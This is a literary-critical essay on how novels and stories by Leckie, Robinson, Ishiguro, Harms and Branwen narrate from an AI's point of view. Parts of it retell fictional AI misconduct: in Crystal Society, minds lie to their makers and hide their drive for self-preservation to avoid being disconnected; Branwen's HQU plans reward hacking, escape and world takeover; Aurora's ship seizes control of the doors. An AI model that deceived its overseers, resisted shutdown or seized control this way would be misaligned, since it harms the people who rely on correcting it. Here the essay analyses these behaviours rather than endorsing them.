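Justice of Toren is a warship that has served an empire called the Radch for two thousand years. Its artificial intelligence controls the ship and thousands of human bodies, called ancillaries, which the Radch takes from the peoples it conquers. In an interview with Bourke (2014), in *Sleeps With Monsters*, Leckie explained that surgeons destroy the body's sense of who it is, then rebuild parts of the brain so that it perceives itself as part of the ship. The procedure kills the person but keeps the body alive. Leckie knew that the story should be in the first person, but this seemed so difficult that she put off starting the novel for years.

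Töyrylä's thesis on Leckie's trilogy, *I Might As Well Be Human. But I'm Not* (2020), closely examines a scene that shows Leckie's solution. Twenty of the ship's bodies, known together as One Esk, are policing an occupied city under a young officer, Lieutenant Awn. Awn sits down with the head priest, and the narrator stands at the entrance while a junior priest sets out cups and bowls. It "also stood some forty meters away, in the temple itself", and outside in the plaza, watching people go by.

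A human guard could use the same ordinary statements to describe a morning's work, with "later" in place of Leckie's "also". Her word shows the reader that a single mind is in three places at once. If she had written "we", readers would have pictured a squad of soldiers. She uses the idea playfully elsewhere. The review *Ancillary Justice by Ann Leckie* highlights a moment when the narrator, bored on duty, opens "three of my mouths" and sings in three voices.

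Having many bodies also lets the narrator report things that a first-person narrator normally can't know. The ship receives a constant stream of data from its officers' bodies, so Awn's emotions are "as transparent to me as glass", although her thoughts are not. Readers don't ask how a novel's omniscient narrator can see into everybody. Töyrylä argues that Leckie makes this convention literal by giving that access to a character and explaining it through technology. Leckie has called the device "a nifty short-circuit" around the limits of first-person narration.

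Justice of Toren can't read the local people, who have no implants, or Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of the Radch, who lives in many bodies at once. When Mianaai comes aboard, she seems "unreal" to the ship because it can see only her outside. People know one another only from the outside, but the ship hardly feels that someone is present if it can't read their hormone levels.

The most alien passage describes a medic connecting a new body to replace a dead one. The body wakes in terror, and its fear raises the heart rates of all the others. "I flailed," the narrator says, and a moment later, "Don't don't don't, I thought at the body, but it wasn't listening." Leckie switches between "I" and "it" for the same pair of arms, and when the mouth begs for help in a foreign language, it is hard to tell who is begging. As the person's identity dies, One Esk grumbles that the medic has picked a body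 "without a decent voice", which matters to it because it likes to sing.

That taste for singing is an early sign that the narrator is less unified than it claims. One Esk took up singing to amuse a lieutenant, and the rest of the ship tolerated the habit as harmless. The narrator sometimes has to write "I–One Esk" and "I–Justice of Toren" to distinguish the two. The distinction becomes important when the ship edits One Esk's memory of a massacre in the temple, and one part of the narrator is surprised by what another part has done.

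### When one body is left

Awn learns that Mianaai is secretly at war with herself, one group of her bodies against another. One faction orders the ship to execute Awn, and the ship obeys, using a body from One Var, a different group of ancillaries from One Esk. Leckie gives that body's thoughts in a long, rambling sentence: the floor will need cleaning, the captain must hear about this, One Esk is about to react and nothing will hide it, and who is One Esk anyway, "except me, myself"? Then One Var lifts the gun and shoots Mianaai in the face. Mianaai destroys the ship, and only one ancillary escapes. She calls herself Breq and narrates the whole book.

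Breq's first scene in *Ancillary Justice* (Leckie, 2013) takes place nearly twenty years after the ship's destruction. She finds one of her former officers, Seivarden, beaten and freezing in the snow. Once she would have known Seivarden's temperature, blood oxygen and injuries without trying. "Now I was blind," she says as she feels for a pulse, though she sees perfectly well by human standards. She also has to remember to have a facial expression, and she works out which one would be suitable before making it.

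"Sometimes I don't know why I do the things I do," Breq says on the first page, trying to explain why she stopped to help. For Breq, this uncertainty is part of the damage, though a reader may find it the most human thing about her. She used to have orders from one moment to the next and now has to act without them. In the sequel, *Ancillary Sword*, Leckie gives her back a little of what she lost by making her captain of another ship, which sends her data about its crew. Her single human brain can handle only a fraction of the data, and she runs into a wall the first time she tries to read it while walking.

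It is unclear how much of Justice of Toren survives in Breq. Leckie told Bourke that events would have gone differently if another ancillary had escaped, and that the ship probably chose Breq on purpose, since she was not the nearest to the shuttle. That suggests the body contributes something despite the surgery. A reviewer in the magazine Strange Horizons observed that the narrator is a very different person in the book's two timelines and hasn't noticed the change. Breq does ask whether anyone's identity is just fragments held together by a useful story, and says she doesn't know.

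### Why a warship has feelings

In Leckie's novel, the Radch designs its ships to have emotions because feelings make small decisions easier. Working Library's *Ancillary Justice* quotes a scene in which a human soldier makes a joke to an ancillary, worries that she has hurt its feelings, and remarks that ships have them. The ancillary agrees and says that without feelings, small decisions turn into "excruciating attempts to compare endless arrays of inconsequential things".

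If the ship had to choose one of forty bowls for an officer's tea, its sensors could find some difference in weight, glaze or temperature between any two of them, but none of the differences would matter. The ship could go on comparing bowls indefinitely unless it simply liked one more than the others. Neurology offers some support for this view. Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of the brain who spent almost half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment, then cheerfully accepted the one Damasio suggested.

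Leckie's argument shows that her ship needs something that does the job emotions do in people, but not that it must have emotions. The ship needs a way to stop comparing bowls, but it could take the first one on the shelf or pick one at random, and even a built-in preference for blue needn't feel like anything.

She gave a second reason in the interview. As she read more about human physiology, it became clearer to her that a being without a human body would not have human emotions. Including many human bodies, she said, "does help with that". Neural tissue plays a similar part in Murderbot, but Justice of Toren has much more flesh to feel with, including real hearts that beat faster when One Esk panics.

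Leckie also doubts that a mind would think more clearly without feelings. Seivarden has been taking kef, a drug that suppresses emotion. Breq says some people take it hoping for "supreme rationality", but that it doesn't work that way. When on kef, Seivarden sits against a wall and has to be told to swallow.

In *Ancillary Justice*, the ship's makers gave it emotions so that it could make decisions quickly, and those emotions also let it love a lieutenant. This explains why it shot the ruler it had obeyed for two thousand years. From then on Breq's motives are easy to follow, because she has lost someone she loved and wants to kill the person responsible. Leckie changed the narrator's senses and the meaning of its pronoun, but its grief and desire for revenge are much like a person's.

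### A ship learns to tell a story

The ship in Robinson's *Aurora* faces a version of the tea-bowl problem on the scale of a whole voyage. It is carrying about two thousand people to the star Tau Ceti, a journey of about 170 years, and its ecosystems are slowly failing. Devi, the engineer who keeps it running, talks to the ship's computer at night and calls it Pauline. When she asks whether it has a summary of how the voyage began, it answers that it has kept all the recordings.

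*A Sleepless Night Aboard The Spaceship*, an extract from Robinson's *Aurora*, includes the order that starts the story. Devi tells the ship to make "a narrative account of the trip that includes all the important particulars". When the ship asks how, she says she doesn't know and tells it to take its "goddamn superposition and collapse it". They have just been discussing quantum measurement, in which each compatible measurement confines a system to a smaller range of possible states until only one remains. Devi means that the ship should do this to its archive. Pressed to explain, she suggests that it summarize, or follow one exemplary person.

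The ship that narrates *Aurora* is dreadful at it at first. Stephanie Foote recounts in Post45's *Stuckness* that it begins by listing the people aboard, the physical specifications and the time left until arrival. Wolfe (2015), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Kim Stanley Robinson*, notes that the ship has trouble distinguishing a human narrative from a systems report, and adds that quite a few science-fiction writers share this problem.

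The ship has no reason to think any detail is unimportant, because any fact about a valve or a bacterium might one day decide whether everybody aboard lives. Foote points out that the conventions of the realist novel sort the clutter of everyday life before the reader sees it. The ship has to do its own sorting, since a complete account would take longer to tell than the voyage took. It also has to choose an order, because many things happen at once and it can mention only one at a time, a problem it sums up as "sentences linear, reality synchronous". It wants a "prioritizing algorithm" but doesn't have one.

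In *Love Story*, Christgau reports that when the ship complains that there is too much to explain, Devi replies that there always is. She tells it to vary its methods, look up "diegesis" (the theorists' word for telling) and read some novels. The ship finally follows her earlier suggestion to choose an exemplary person, and picks her daughter, Freya. From then on it can decide what to leave out, because events matter to the story if they matter to Freya or if she goes somewhere that shows how the rest of the ship lives. Fludernik would have predicted something like this, since the systems report becomes a novel once the ship tells it through what happens to one person.

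Devi then says that the ship is supposed to use metaphors to make things clearer "or more vivid or something", and admits that she isn't much of a writer. The ship consults the scholarly literature and finds that the likenesses behind metaphors seem arbitrary. It considers calling them "metaphorical similarities", but objects that this is circular, and that circular definitions are dangerous for an AI because it may never get out of them. It says such a problem is like a snake eating its own tail, or like a whirlpool, and then notices what it has done ("aha, a metaphor").

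Clarke (2021), in *Neocybernetic Posthumanism and the AI Imaginary*, quotes this passage as an example of the ship becoming aware of its own language choices. The joke makes quite a good argument, since the ship could find no rule that justifies metaphor but couldn't explain this without using two metaphors. It goes on using metaphors and for a while labels them. When it calls its cameras and microphones its eyes and ears, and their recordings its memory, it adds, "A metaphor, obviously." Most authors let a computer narrator "see" and "remember" without comment.

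In a more important sentence, the ship looks back on its conversations with Devi and writes that one could perhaps say she made it what it is, and perhaps assert, as a corollary, that "ship loved her". Strange Horizons quotes the line in a review of the novel. The ship hedges twice but doesn't label the claim a metaphor. It treats love as something that might follow logically from the facts.

The sentence also shows how the ship avoids saying "I". In its early narration it calls itself "ship" or uses "one". It switches to "we" during a crisis. The settlers have reached Aurora, a moon of one of Tau Ceti's planets, and found something in its environment that kills them. Those still aboard begin to fight over whether to try another moon or go back to Earth. "Ship decided to intervene," it writes. "Which is to say, ipso facto, We intervened." It locks the doors between the ship's habitats and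 puts out fires with artificial rain. When people ask what right it has to do this, it answers in a thousand voices, just below the volume at which sound hurts, that it is the rule of law.

"We" is the more accurate pronoun for a machine made of many subsystems, as Clarke says. But the ship has observed, recorded and advised for generations without needing a first person. The timing of "we" suggests that the ship also needs one because it has now done something that others may blame it for.

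Justice of Toren, the ship that narrates Ancillary Justice, says "I" although it has many bodies, while Robinson's ship in Aurora says "we" although it has one hull. Neither pronoun quite fits, because English has only a singular, which readers associate with a person, and a plural, which they associate with a group. O'Key found no long work in the voice of an animal collective, but Robinson sustains a machine's "we" for long stretches. His task is easier because his "we" speaks with a single mind and its parts rarely disagree.

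### What the ship concludes about itself

After the split, some of the settlers stay behind and the rest turn back, sleeping through most of the return journey, which leaves the ship with fewer people to describe and more time to think. Robinson calls this part of the book "The Hard Problem", after the philosophers' name for the question of why physical processes come with any experience. The ship first decides that "the so-called I" that arises from all its inputs, processing and outputs is nothing more or less than the narrative it is writing on Devi's orders. Then it reconsiders, writing that "we are bigger, more complex, more accomplished than our narrative is."

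The second thoughts are right, at least about the ship. It had been running valves and steering for well over a century before Devi asked for a story. Something had to choose Freya and reject the first drafts before there was a narrative that could make up a self. A more limited version of the first idea might still hold, in which the narrative lets the ship treat all this activity as the doings of one thing, which it can then describe and take responsibility for. Töyrylä notes in connection with Breq that narrative psychologists say something similar about people, that our sense of staying the same person depends on the stories we tell about ourselves.

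By this point the ship has also found its prioritizing algorithm, or something close to it. It comes to think that love is "a kind of giving of attention", usually to another consciousness, and that giving attention in this way organizes the universe for the giver. Just as Leckie's ship needs feelings to choose among countless equal things, Robinson's ship learns which of its countless recordings to include in its narrative by caring about the people they show. It calls bringing those people home a labour of love that gave its existence meaning. It delivers nearly all of them safely to Earth but does not survive a last pass close to the Sun, so someone else narrates the ending.

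Robinson doesn't offer this as a forecast. When an interviewer in Barnes & Noble's *A.I., Poetry, and the Generational Divide* asked whether computers would simply get better at imitating consciousness, he answered "Maybe", adding that neither he nor anyone else knew much about AI because the terms were fuzzy. In e-flux's *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, he is confident that humans will remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history", though the ship in *Aurora* comes close to being an exception when it locks the doors.

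Robinson's ship starts with sensor readings and struggles towards metaphor. Language models have since learned to write in nearly the opposite order. They start with an enormous amount of human writing, so they readily use metaphor and the word "I", and engineers may have to connect them to sensors afterwards. *Aurora* is therefore more useful as a comedy about what human stories take for granted than as a prediction of how machines would learn to write. After watching the ship struggle over its first drafts, a reader will notice how much other narrators leave out.

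The ship that narrates *Aurora* still writes for a human audience. Devi directs the style, Freya is the protagonist, and the ship judges each draft by whether a person could follow it. The ship's motives are also human by the end, but Robinson lets it acquire them over hundreds of pages, where most authors would have given it those motives at the start.

### How Klara sees

Klara narrates in simple, courteous English, without having to learn how. She is an Artificial Friend, or AF, a solar-powered robot that parents buy as a companion for a teenager. A girl called Josie chooses her from a shop. Josie is seriously ill, apparently because of a genetic treatment that parents buy to improve their children's prospects. The same treatment probably killed her elder sister. Klara is meant to keep Josie from being lonely, but she soon decides that she must also save Josie's life.

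Klara's eyesight is good, but when a scene is crowded, unfamiliar or tense, her view of it divides into boxes, like panels on a screen, and the contents of neighbouring boxes may not match. On a trip to a waterfall, Josie's mother asks Klara to pretend to be Josie, who is too ill to come. The mother's face fills several boxes at once, and her eyes look cruelly amused in one and full of sadness in another.

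A human observer would probably merge these impressions and say that the mother had mixed feelings, or would notice only one of them. Klara reports the parts before she has put them together. Ishiguro never explains the mechanism, but the reader can combine the parts without an explanation. This is close to what Nagel proposed, since it conveys the structure of an unfamiliar perception without claiming to convey what it feels like. It also makes it easier to understand the mother, who is rehearsing for her daughter's death and hates both the rehearsal and the robot that makes it possible.

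Torres-Romero (2025), in *Technical Narrators and the Possibilities of Cognitive Assemblages*, considers another difference, which is that Klara tells the story from memory. Human memory fades and changes with emotion, while Klara appears to retrieve stored data, so she ought to be more reliable. But she tells the story from a scrapyard, where her kind go through what the novel calls a "slow fade", though she insists that she can still put everything in its place. Readers have to decide how far to believe her, but the worry is deterioration rather than self-deception, the usual worry with Ishiguro's narrators.

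### How Klara comes to believe in the Sun

Klara gets her energy from sunlight, which she calls nourishment, and her great mistake starts from this fact. From the shop window she sees a beggar and his dog lying so still in a doorway that she concludes they have died. The next morning the Sun shines on them and she sees that they are alive. She infers that the Sun revived them with a special kind of nourishment.

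Then workmen park a machine marked "Cootings" outside the shop, and its smoke darkens the window for days. Klara, who always calls the Sun "he", concludes that he must hate the machine. Later, from Josie's house, she sees him go down behind a neighbour's barn each evening. She thinks he stops there to rest and that she could go and speak to him.

Klara goes to the barn at sunset and offers to destroy the Cootings Machine if the Sun will heal Josie in return. On a trip to the city she finds the machine and, with help from Josie's father, sabotages it using fluid from inside her head, though losing the fluid may impair her. Soon afterwards she sees another machine just like it, pumping out smoke. She is dismayed but returns to the barn and pleads that Josie and Rick, the boy next door, truly love each other, and that the Sun must care about that.

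The reader knows that the beggar was asleep, that the Sun is nowhere near the barn, and that breaking one road-repair machine won't do much for the climate. Ishiguro doesn't have to say so, because Klara describes what she sees so exactly that the reader can work out the facts even when she draws the wrong conclusion from them. Torres-Romero quotes the critic N. Katherine Hayles, who says Klara "combines astute observation with deep naivete about the world". The method depends on both, since Klara's observations let the reader correct the mistakes her naivete causes.

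Klara's reasoning is strange mainly because she starts from the only kind of creature she knows from the inside, one that weakens in the dark and recovers in the light, and assumes that people work the same way. Yudkowsky complained that humans predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place. Klara does the same with human bodies, using her own robot body as the model. She also thinks the Sun has preferences and can be persuaded, which makes her the novel's most determined anthropomorphizer. Readers do something similar when they attribute kindness to Klara, a solar-powered machine.

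Then, one dark morning when Josie seems to be dying, the clouds part. Klara gets the others to open the blinds, and sunlight floods the bed. Josie sits up and gets better from that day. Ishiguro gives no medical explanation. Klara has made enough errors to justify a sceptic in calling it coincidence, but the reader can no longer feel quite so superior to her.

Klara's devotion is easy to understand. She prays, makes a vow, gives up part of herself to keep it, and tells nobody in case that spoils the effect. People of many religions have done the same for sick children. Josie recovers, grows up and leaves for college, and Klara ends up in the scrapyard without complaining. Her lack of resentment could be her most robotic trait, since a human nurse treated like that would probably be bitter, but it may have more to do with her being an Ishiguro narrator. Torres-Romero compares her with Kathy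 H., the narrator of Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, a human clone raised for her organs who is just as accepting.

### Humann's thesis

Heather Duerre Humann discusses all three novels in *A tale told by a machine*. According to the publisher's summary, she argues that the self is an illusion and that machines are enough like people for humanist principles to apply to them.

If nobody really has a self, it is unclear what humanist principles protect in a person, let alone in a warship. There are at least two possible answers. People and machines might be alike because neither has a unified self and both rely on stories instead. Or the principles might depend on something simpler, such as the ability to suffer, which a creature could have without a unified self. On that view, the terrified body on the medic's table deserves help because it can suffer.

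*Ancillary Justice* fits the first part of the thesis fairly well, although Breq asks whether identity is a fiction and declines to answer. It also fits the second part, since readers side with Breq because she loves and grieves as they do. But in the trilogy's third book, *Ancillary Mercy*, Breq saves a space station by declaring that AIs are a species separate from humans. A treaty with very dangerous aliens forbids attacks on any species that counts as significant, so Mianaai has to withdraw. Breq wins protection for AIs by insisting on their difference from humans, which the second part of Humann's thesis plays down. Humann's list includes only the first novel, so this doesn't refute her reading of it, but it suggests that Leckie saw another way to argue for machines.

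In *Aurora*, the ship states the illusion theory almost word for word, then partly retracts it. It says little about extending human principles to machines. It asks for no rights and announces that it is the law. The pressing question for the passengers is whether the ship will respect their principles when it controls every door.

*Klara and the Sun* is the hardest case for Humann because one of its characters, Capaldi, holds something like her thesis and puts it to alarming use. Josie's mother has hired him to build a replica of her daughter, which Klara is to inhabit if Josie dies so that she can carry on as her. Capaldi believes that the human self is less special than people suppose, that a machine is not so different, and that Josie contains nothing unique that Klara couldn't reproduce. He concludes that a grieving mother may use a machine as a replacement for her child. Klara's likeness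 to a human makes her useful to the family but gives her no claim on them, and when she asks what would happen to her present body, the mother dismisses the question.

Klara comes to disagree with Capaldi. Looking back from the scrapyard, she thinks he was searching in the wrong place, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, not inside Josie herself. Klara could have copied Josie perfectly and still failed. The self she describes is real but, unlike the old humanist self, lies partly in other people.

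Some scholars read the machines themselves in this way. Clarke's account of *Aurora*, written before Humann's book appeared, differs from hers on both points. He thinks the ship constructs a real sense of self by taking part in the shared history of the people aboard. He also admires the novel for uniting humans and machines in a common project, to which the ship can belong without having to qualify as nearly human. He contrasts this with the fictional AIs that outgrow people and leave, such as Samantha in the film *Her*.

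Torres-Romero reads Klara in a similar way, using Hayles's idea of a "cognitive assemblage", a network in which people and technical systems interpret things and make decisions together. Hayles defines cognition broadly enough to include a tree turning its leaves to the light and a trading algorithm, neither of which has to be conscious. On this view, Klara matters as part of a household whose feelings and decisions she mediates, whether or not she is conscious. Torres-Romero doesn't claim that a real AF would be conscious.

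Clarke also warns against reading Robinson's ship as a portrait of real software. Drawing on the sociologist Elena Esposito, he says that algorithms communicate successfully with people without understanding anything, and can do without "unnecessarily complex replicas of selfhood". This was a reasonable description of search engines and recommendation systems at the time. Companies have since given hundreds of millions of people access to chatbots that say "I", and these have proved popular, though that doesn't settle whether replicas of selfhood are necessary.

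The relational readings avoid Humann's difficulty because they can attribute a self to machines without first denying that selves exist. They have more trouble with the end of Ishiguro's novel. If Klara's self consists of her ties to Josie's family, little of it remains once they no longer need her, and there is hardly anyone for them to wrong by leaving her in a scrapyard. Yet most readers feel that the family has wronged her, because she has narrated the whole book in the same patient, mistaken voice and is still narrating from the scrapyard.

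## Crystal Society and "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World"

The robot in Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016) switches from "we" to "I", whereas Robinson's ship begins to say "we" when it has done something it may have to answer for. Several minds share the robot's body, so "we" is accurate. But when its makers take the plural as a sign of mental illness and prepare to disconnect it, the minds start saying "I" to stay alive.

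80,000 Hours describes Harms as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he has worked since 2017 on keeping AI systems steerable. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning under a pseudonym, linked the sentences of his short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to research papers. Wells imagined Murderbot by asking what she would do in its place, whereas Harms bases his narrator on a system for sharing control of a body and Branwen bases his AI on a training run.

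### One robot, several minds

The robot, Socrates, sits in a university laboratory in Rome. Its makers gave it several goals and expected them to merge into one self, much as the two halves of a human brain work together through the nerves that join them. Instead, each goal became a separate mind, and the minds call one another brother and sister. Harms explains the minds in detail but not the crystal computer they run on, which the Goodreads blurb describes as "far too advanced to be made by human hands".

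Dream cares only about being clever, and would avoid answering "four" if asked to add two and two. Vista wants to perceive the whole universe from every point of view. Face, the narrator, wants to understand human beings and have every one of them adore it. These purposes go deeper than a person's ambitions, because even an ambitious person sometimes acts out of hunger or tiredness, while Face acts only to serve its purpose. In *Sociedad*, the free Spanish edition of the novel, Face says "nosotros éramos nuestros objetivos", or "we were our goals" (Harms, 2021).

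Purpose also determines what each mind can see. Face explains that a farmer may see a weed where a hunter sees a plant that an animal has just bitten. When Face first wakes, it can do complicated mathematics but cannot recognise a desk, which looks like patches of light and dark with some lines. When it asks Vista to show it where the people's faces are, Vista blacks out everything else in the room, but Face still can't tell the mouths from the eyes.

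### How the minds bargain

Only one mind at a time can control the robot's mouth and limbs, so the minds spend a currency they call strength to take control. The spent strength gradually passes to the minds that were overruled. If the others keep overruling a mind named Vista, it gains strength until it can win an argument that matters to it.

Strength also moves between the minds without any of them deciding it should. When Vista helps Face pick out a human shape, some of Face's strength flows to Vista. Face compares this to gratitude, though neither cares about the other. Vista helps because it wants the strength and because Face may save them all from the scientists. The minds can also trade strength for information or borrow it by promising a later favour.

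The novel's first big decision starts with a lapse of attention. Dr Naresh, one of the scientists, has been talking to the robot for fourteen minutes, but Vista, who was supposed to listen, became absorbed in how well his trousers fit. The robot lies that it was busy running diagnostics and adds that individual humans rarely say anything valuable. Naresh starts pacing and muttering. One of the minds remembers that he did this shortly before the scientists destroyed an earlier version of Growth, another of the siblings.

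Most of the minds consider this irrelevant, but the new Growth disagrees and uses some strength to make the robot ask Naresh whether he is going to kill one of them. Speech is slower than thought, so Growth tries to earn some of the strength back while the robot is still talking. It tells the others that any of them could be next, and that the scientists killed Vista the day before. The present Vista, a replacement the scientists installed that morning, did not know this. It checks the shared memory and finds that Growth is right, and Growth regains some strength.

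The question nearly destroys them all. Naresh protests that a module is just a subprogram and can't die. The robot replies that nobody said "I" would die, and that "I" and "we" are different. Naresh realises that the goals have failed to merge and calls the condition deeply pathological. His colleague Mira Gallo, who oversees the project's ethics, arrives with three muscular students. She argues that a system with no wish to preserve itself wouldn't ask about death, and she wants to disconnect the robot. Vista asks to stand up and feel the students' arms, but the others refuse.

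They now have a few seconds to find something to say. Naresh has been judging the state of their mind from their grammar, so they could change it. A couple of minds object that a singular pronoun would be a lie and would make it harder for the humans to understand and help them. The majority uses its strength to overrule them, because all of the minds may die now and any harm from the lie will come later. From then on the robot will speak as one mind with many purposes. It tells the scientists that it has repaired itself, thanks Naresh for pointing out the error, and says it feels much better.

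The bargaining system explains this outcome without giving any of the minds a personality. It works like an auction in which the losers share the winning bid, so each mind tends to win when it cares most. But the system measures how much a mind cares, not whether it is right, so the objectors' good argument made no difference. The system doesn't protect the weak either. When the scientists came for the old Vista, it begged and fought, and the others did nothing because they knew a new Vista would replace it.

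### A narrator who wants to be known

During the emergency, the minds consider claiming that they changed their grammar to save the scientists some work. None of them knows how readily humans would believe a claim of altruism. Growth has been asking for a new mind that understands people, and the majority finally agrees to create one, named Face.

The other minds want the scientists' goodwill as a means of keeping the robot running, but they give it to Face as a final goal. This neatly gives a machine a human interest without giving it human nature. It also endangers the other minds, because Face wants admiration for its own sake and may go on wanting it when this no longer helps them. Within moments of waking, Face considers attacking them for letting the scientists' opinion of them fall so low.

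Face's purpose gives it an unusually good reason to tell a story, since it gets what it wants if people read to the end and think about it afterwards. Robinson's ship, by contrast, narrates because an engineer orders it to. Face opens the novel by addressing human readers whom it believes to be prisoners in a false world, and it urges them to find the truth "para que puedas conocerme" (so that "you can know me").

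The same purpose explains why Face sounds human. It describes Dream by referring to a test in which people list as many uses as they can for a feather. It describes its first sight of the laboratory by asking readers to remember looking at Chinese or Arabic writing before they could read it. A narrator that wanted human admiration would learn to choose comparisons like these. Its siblings would be poor narrators. Vista would try to record everything, as Robinson's ship does in its first drafts, and Dream would probably refuse to tell the story in an order readers expected.

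Harms also lets Face, a first-person narrator, report what several characters were thinking before Face existed. Face replays the scene with Naresh from the siblings' shared memories, which include many of their thoughts. Leckie's warship, by comparison, could read its officers' emotions but not their thoughts.

Face admits that it simplifies its account, which lets Harms acknowledge his own simplifications inside the fiction. It says that none of its siblings has a gender and that it calls them "brother" and "sister" only for the reader's convenience. The siblings appear to talk in sentences, but Face explains that they actually place experiences in a shared memory and invite one another to imagine them. Dream's first message, for example, gave Face its name as a mass of colours, textures, temperatures and voices in a dozen languages. Face also warns that its agents will have to translate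 the story and will lose some details. Harms released the novel under a licence that lets anyone translate it without asking. He has said that he put the series out with "pretty minimal effort" and gave the first book away.

Face is careful about how it describes its feelings, at least at first. When it discovers that the scientists are studying it, and therefore want to know it, it reports a wave of pleasure. It then says that it would be lying to call itself happy, because its kind do not know happiness, sadness or anger as people do, but that if it were human it would have been grinning and dancing. The reader learns how strongly Face reacts, and to what, without having to accept that Face feels joy.

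Face's attitude to death is more impressive. Face has no inherited urge to survive and says it would be content to be dead if it could still know people and have them know it. It rejects death only because death makes this impossible. Self-preservation is purely an instrumental goal for Face, and Harms doesn't add any fear to make it convincing.

The human scientists think they have removed the desire for self-preservation. Naresh assures Gallo that a cooperative goal they installed now suppresses it, and the minds choose not to correct him. Socrates has learned to look like a machine that follows instructions and accepts changes to itself. Harms later specialised in almost exactly this problem. 80,000 Hours calls his main research interest corrigibility, which means making an AI do both, to the exclusion of nearly every other goal.

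This also makes Face hard to trust. Its family has already chosen its pronoun to deceive people, and Face cares more than any of them about winning people over. In the opening address, it says that being separated from its human friends is agony and burns its soul. This may be true, or Face may have learned that readers warm to a narrator who suffers.

### How a model decides that it may be Clippy

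Clippy was the cartoon paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office that popped up to say it looked as if you were writing a letter. AI researchers borrowed the name for the paperclip maximizer, and Branwen's title combines the two. His story follows HQU, an experimental model at an invented company called MoogleBook. The researcher in charge starts the run because a reviewer has asked for error bars, then goes out drinking. HQU begins as random code, and an automatic search keeps whichever versions earn the most reward on a huge range of games and tasks, including predicting the next word of internet texts.

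At three in the morning, HQU's abilities jump. It forms the concept of an agent that exists in a world, and it can now apply this concept to itself, which makes everything else easier to predict. "HQU now has an I," Branwen writes. HQU also works out that it is in training, and that the reward it has been seeking comes from software running on computers like its own.

HQU then reads an old web text, a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy. The company had censored the training data, but its list of banned words apparently did not include "paperclip". To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to work out what Clippy wants, and it is very good at this because it has practised on the writing of countless people. It notices that its own history looks just like the early life of a dangerous AI, and considers that it might be Clippy. HQU gives this idea a probability of about one in 100,000,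 and keeps it because the idea slightly improves its predictions.

In a later session, HQU reads a review of a game about paperclips and plays the role of Clippy through to the end. It imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, turning the reward up, and taking over the world so that nobody can ever turn the reward down. HQU estimates that the reward would be larger than anything it has seen, so even a one in 100,000 chance of getting it is enough to justify trying. If ordinary good behaviour earns one point, that chance at more than 100,000 points is worth more on average, provided the gamble has no other downside.

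HQU's choices begin to drift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack, and it treats this drift as evidence that it is Clippy. If Clippy is ten times as likely as any other system to practise hacking, the odds that HQU is Clippy rise tenfold each time it catches itself practising. Two such observations take the probability from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. In Branwen's story, the probability reaches roughly that level and keeps climbing. HQU asks itself "What Would Clippy Do?" and does it, which leaves it with very little doubt that it is Clippy.

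HQU is mistaken here, because it behaves like Clippy as a result of already considering the idea that it is Clippy, so its behaviour is almost no new evidence for the idea. Somebody who reads in a horoscope that he will quarrel with his sister, and then rings her to start a quarrel, hasn't confirmed the horoscope. Branwen seems aware of this, since he calls the idea delusional when he introduces it. HQU still becomes a good deal like Clippy by acting on it.

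HQU takes an identity and a plan from human writing, but its final goal is still the reward it had from the start, and it never wants paperclips. It understands that its makers would call its plan cheating, but as Branwen writes, "HQU is not stupid—HQU just doesn't care."

This goal makes the AI's later behaviour easy to follow. Once free, it could hide for years, but it can't be completely certain that nobody has noticed it, and the reward at stake is enormous, so it moves fast. Near the end it believes that no other civilisations exist, but it can't be completely certain of that either, so it prepares to spread beyond Earth. A reader who understands one of these decisions could predict the other without imagining any feeling behind it.

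### Declining to discuss its inner life

Branwen's narrator describes the machine from the outside and makes most of the jokes. The narrator first calls the machine "HQU", then wonders whether this should be "Clippy", and uses only "Clippy" after the machine acts on its new identity, tacitly accepting the machine's belief about itself. A reader on the forum LessWrong called the slow change "delightfully chilling".

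Late in the story, when the machine is close to destroying humanity, the narrator explains that the machine isn't really conscious. It has "no qualia, no intentionality, no true self-awareness" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). The narrator says it only fake-plans and takes fake actions, then adds in brackets, "The deaths, however, are real."

In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader was confused that Branwen had described the machine doing many things that seemed to show consciousness, but then appeared to deny that it was conscious. The reader wondered whether he meant the denial or was mocking people who think humans are special. Branwen replied that he was mocking them. His serious point was that claims about what an AI can never "really" do matter to safety only if they predict something it will fail to do. If a machine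 can fold proteins or command drones without consciousness, he argued, then consciousness is "completely irrelevant to AI safety questions".

This doesn't commit Branwen to saying that the machine is conscious. He ridicules one argument that it isn't and otherwise leaves the matter open, which suits a story about what the machine does to people. The same reader accepted the point about safety but replied that consciousness would still affect how people ought to treat powerful AIs and whether to give them rights. Wells wrote about that question, but Branwen doesn't need to address it because nobody in his story could mistreat the machine.

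As Fludernik's theory would predict, the human experience missing from the AI appears elsewhere in the story, mostly in the researcher. He appears at intervals in brackets, waking with a sudden fear that he has forgotten something, losing money when a cryptocurrency collapses, and arguing online when he should be working. He never finds out that he caused any of it. Branwen uses these brackets to interrupt the machine with a human, whereas Wells uses them to interrupt a humanlike voice with the machine's perceptions.

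### How personality comes back

Both authors give their machines more personality than the mechanisms require. Branwen's Clippy is pleased to find a new computer, and its improved successors pity the first version for its stupidity. At one point, Clippy "simulates that it would internally smile in satisfaction", much like Face's remark that it would have danced if it were human. Each author presents the human reaction as hypothetical, but the reader still pictures it.

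In *Crystal Society*, the siblings soon seem like a quarrelsome family. Dream keeps making unhelpful remarks. As the others panic about Naresh, it observes that everything leads to a murder in the end and that the only question is how long the dominoes take to fall. Vista can't keep its mind on a conversation, and Growth nags. Harms could defend these humanlike habits as consequences of the siblings' purposes. A mind that values only cleverness will say clever things at bad moments, and a mind that wants to see everything will get distracted by details such as trousers. On this view, personality is how a fixed purpose appears from outside, so it doesn't show that Harms has given the siblings human minds.

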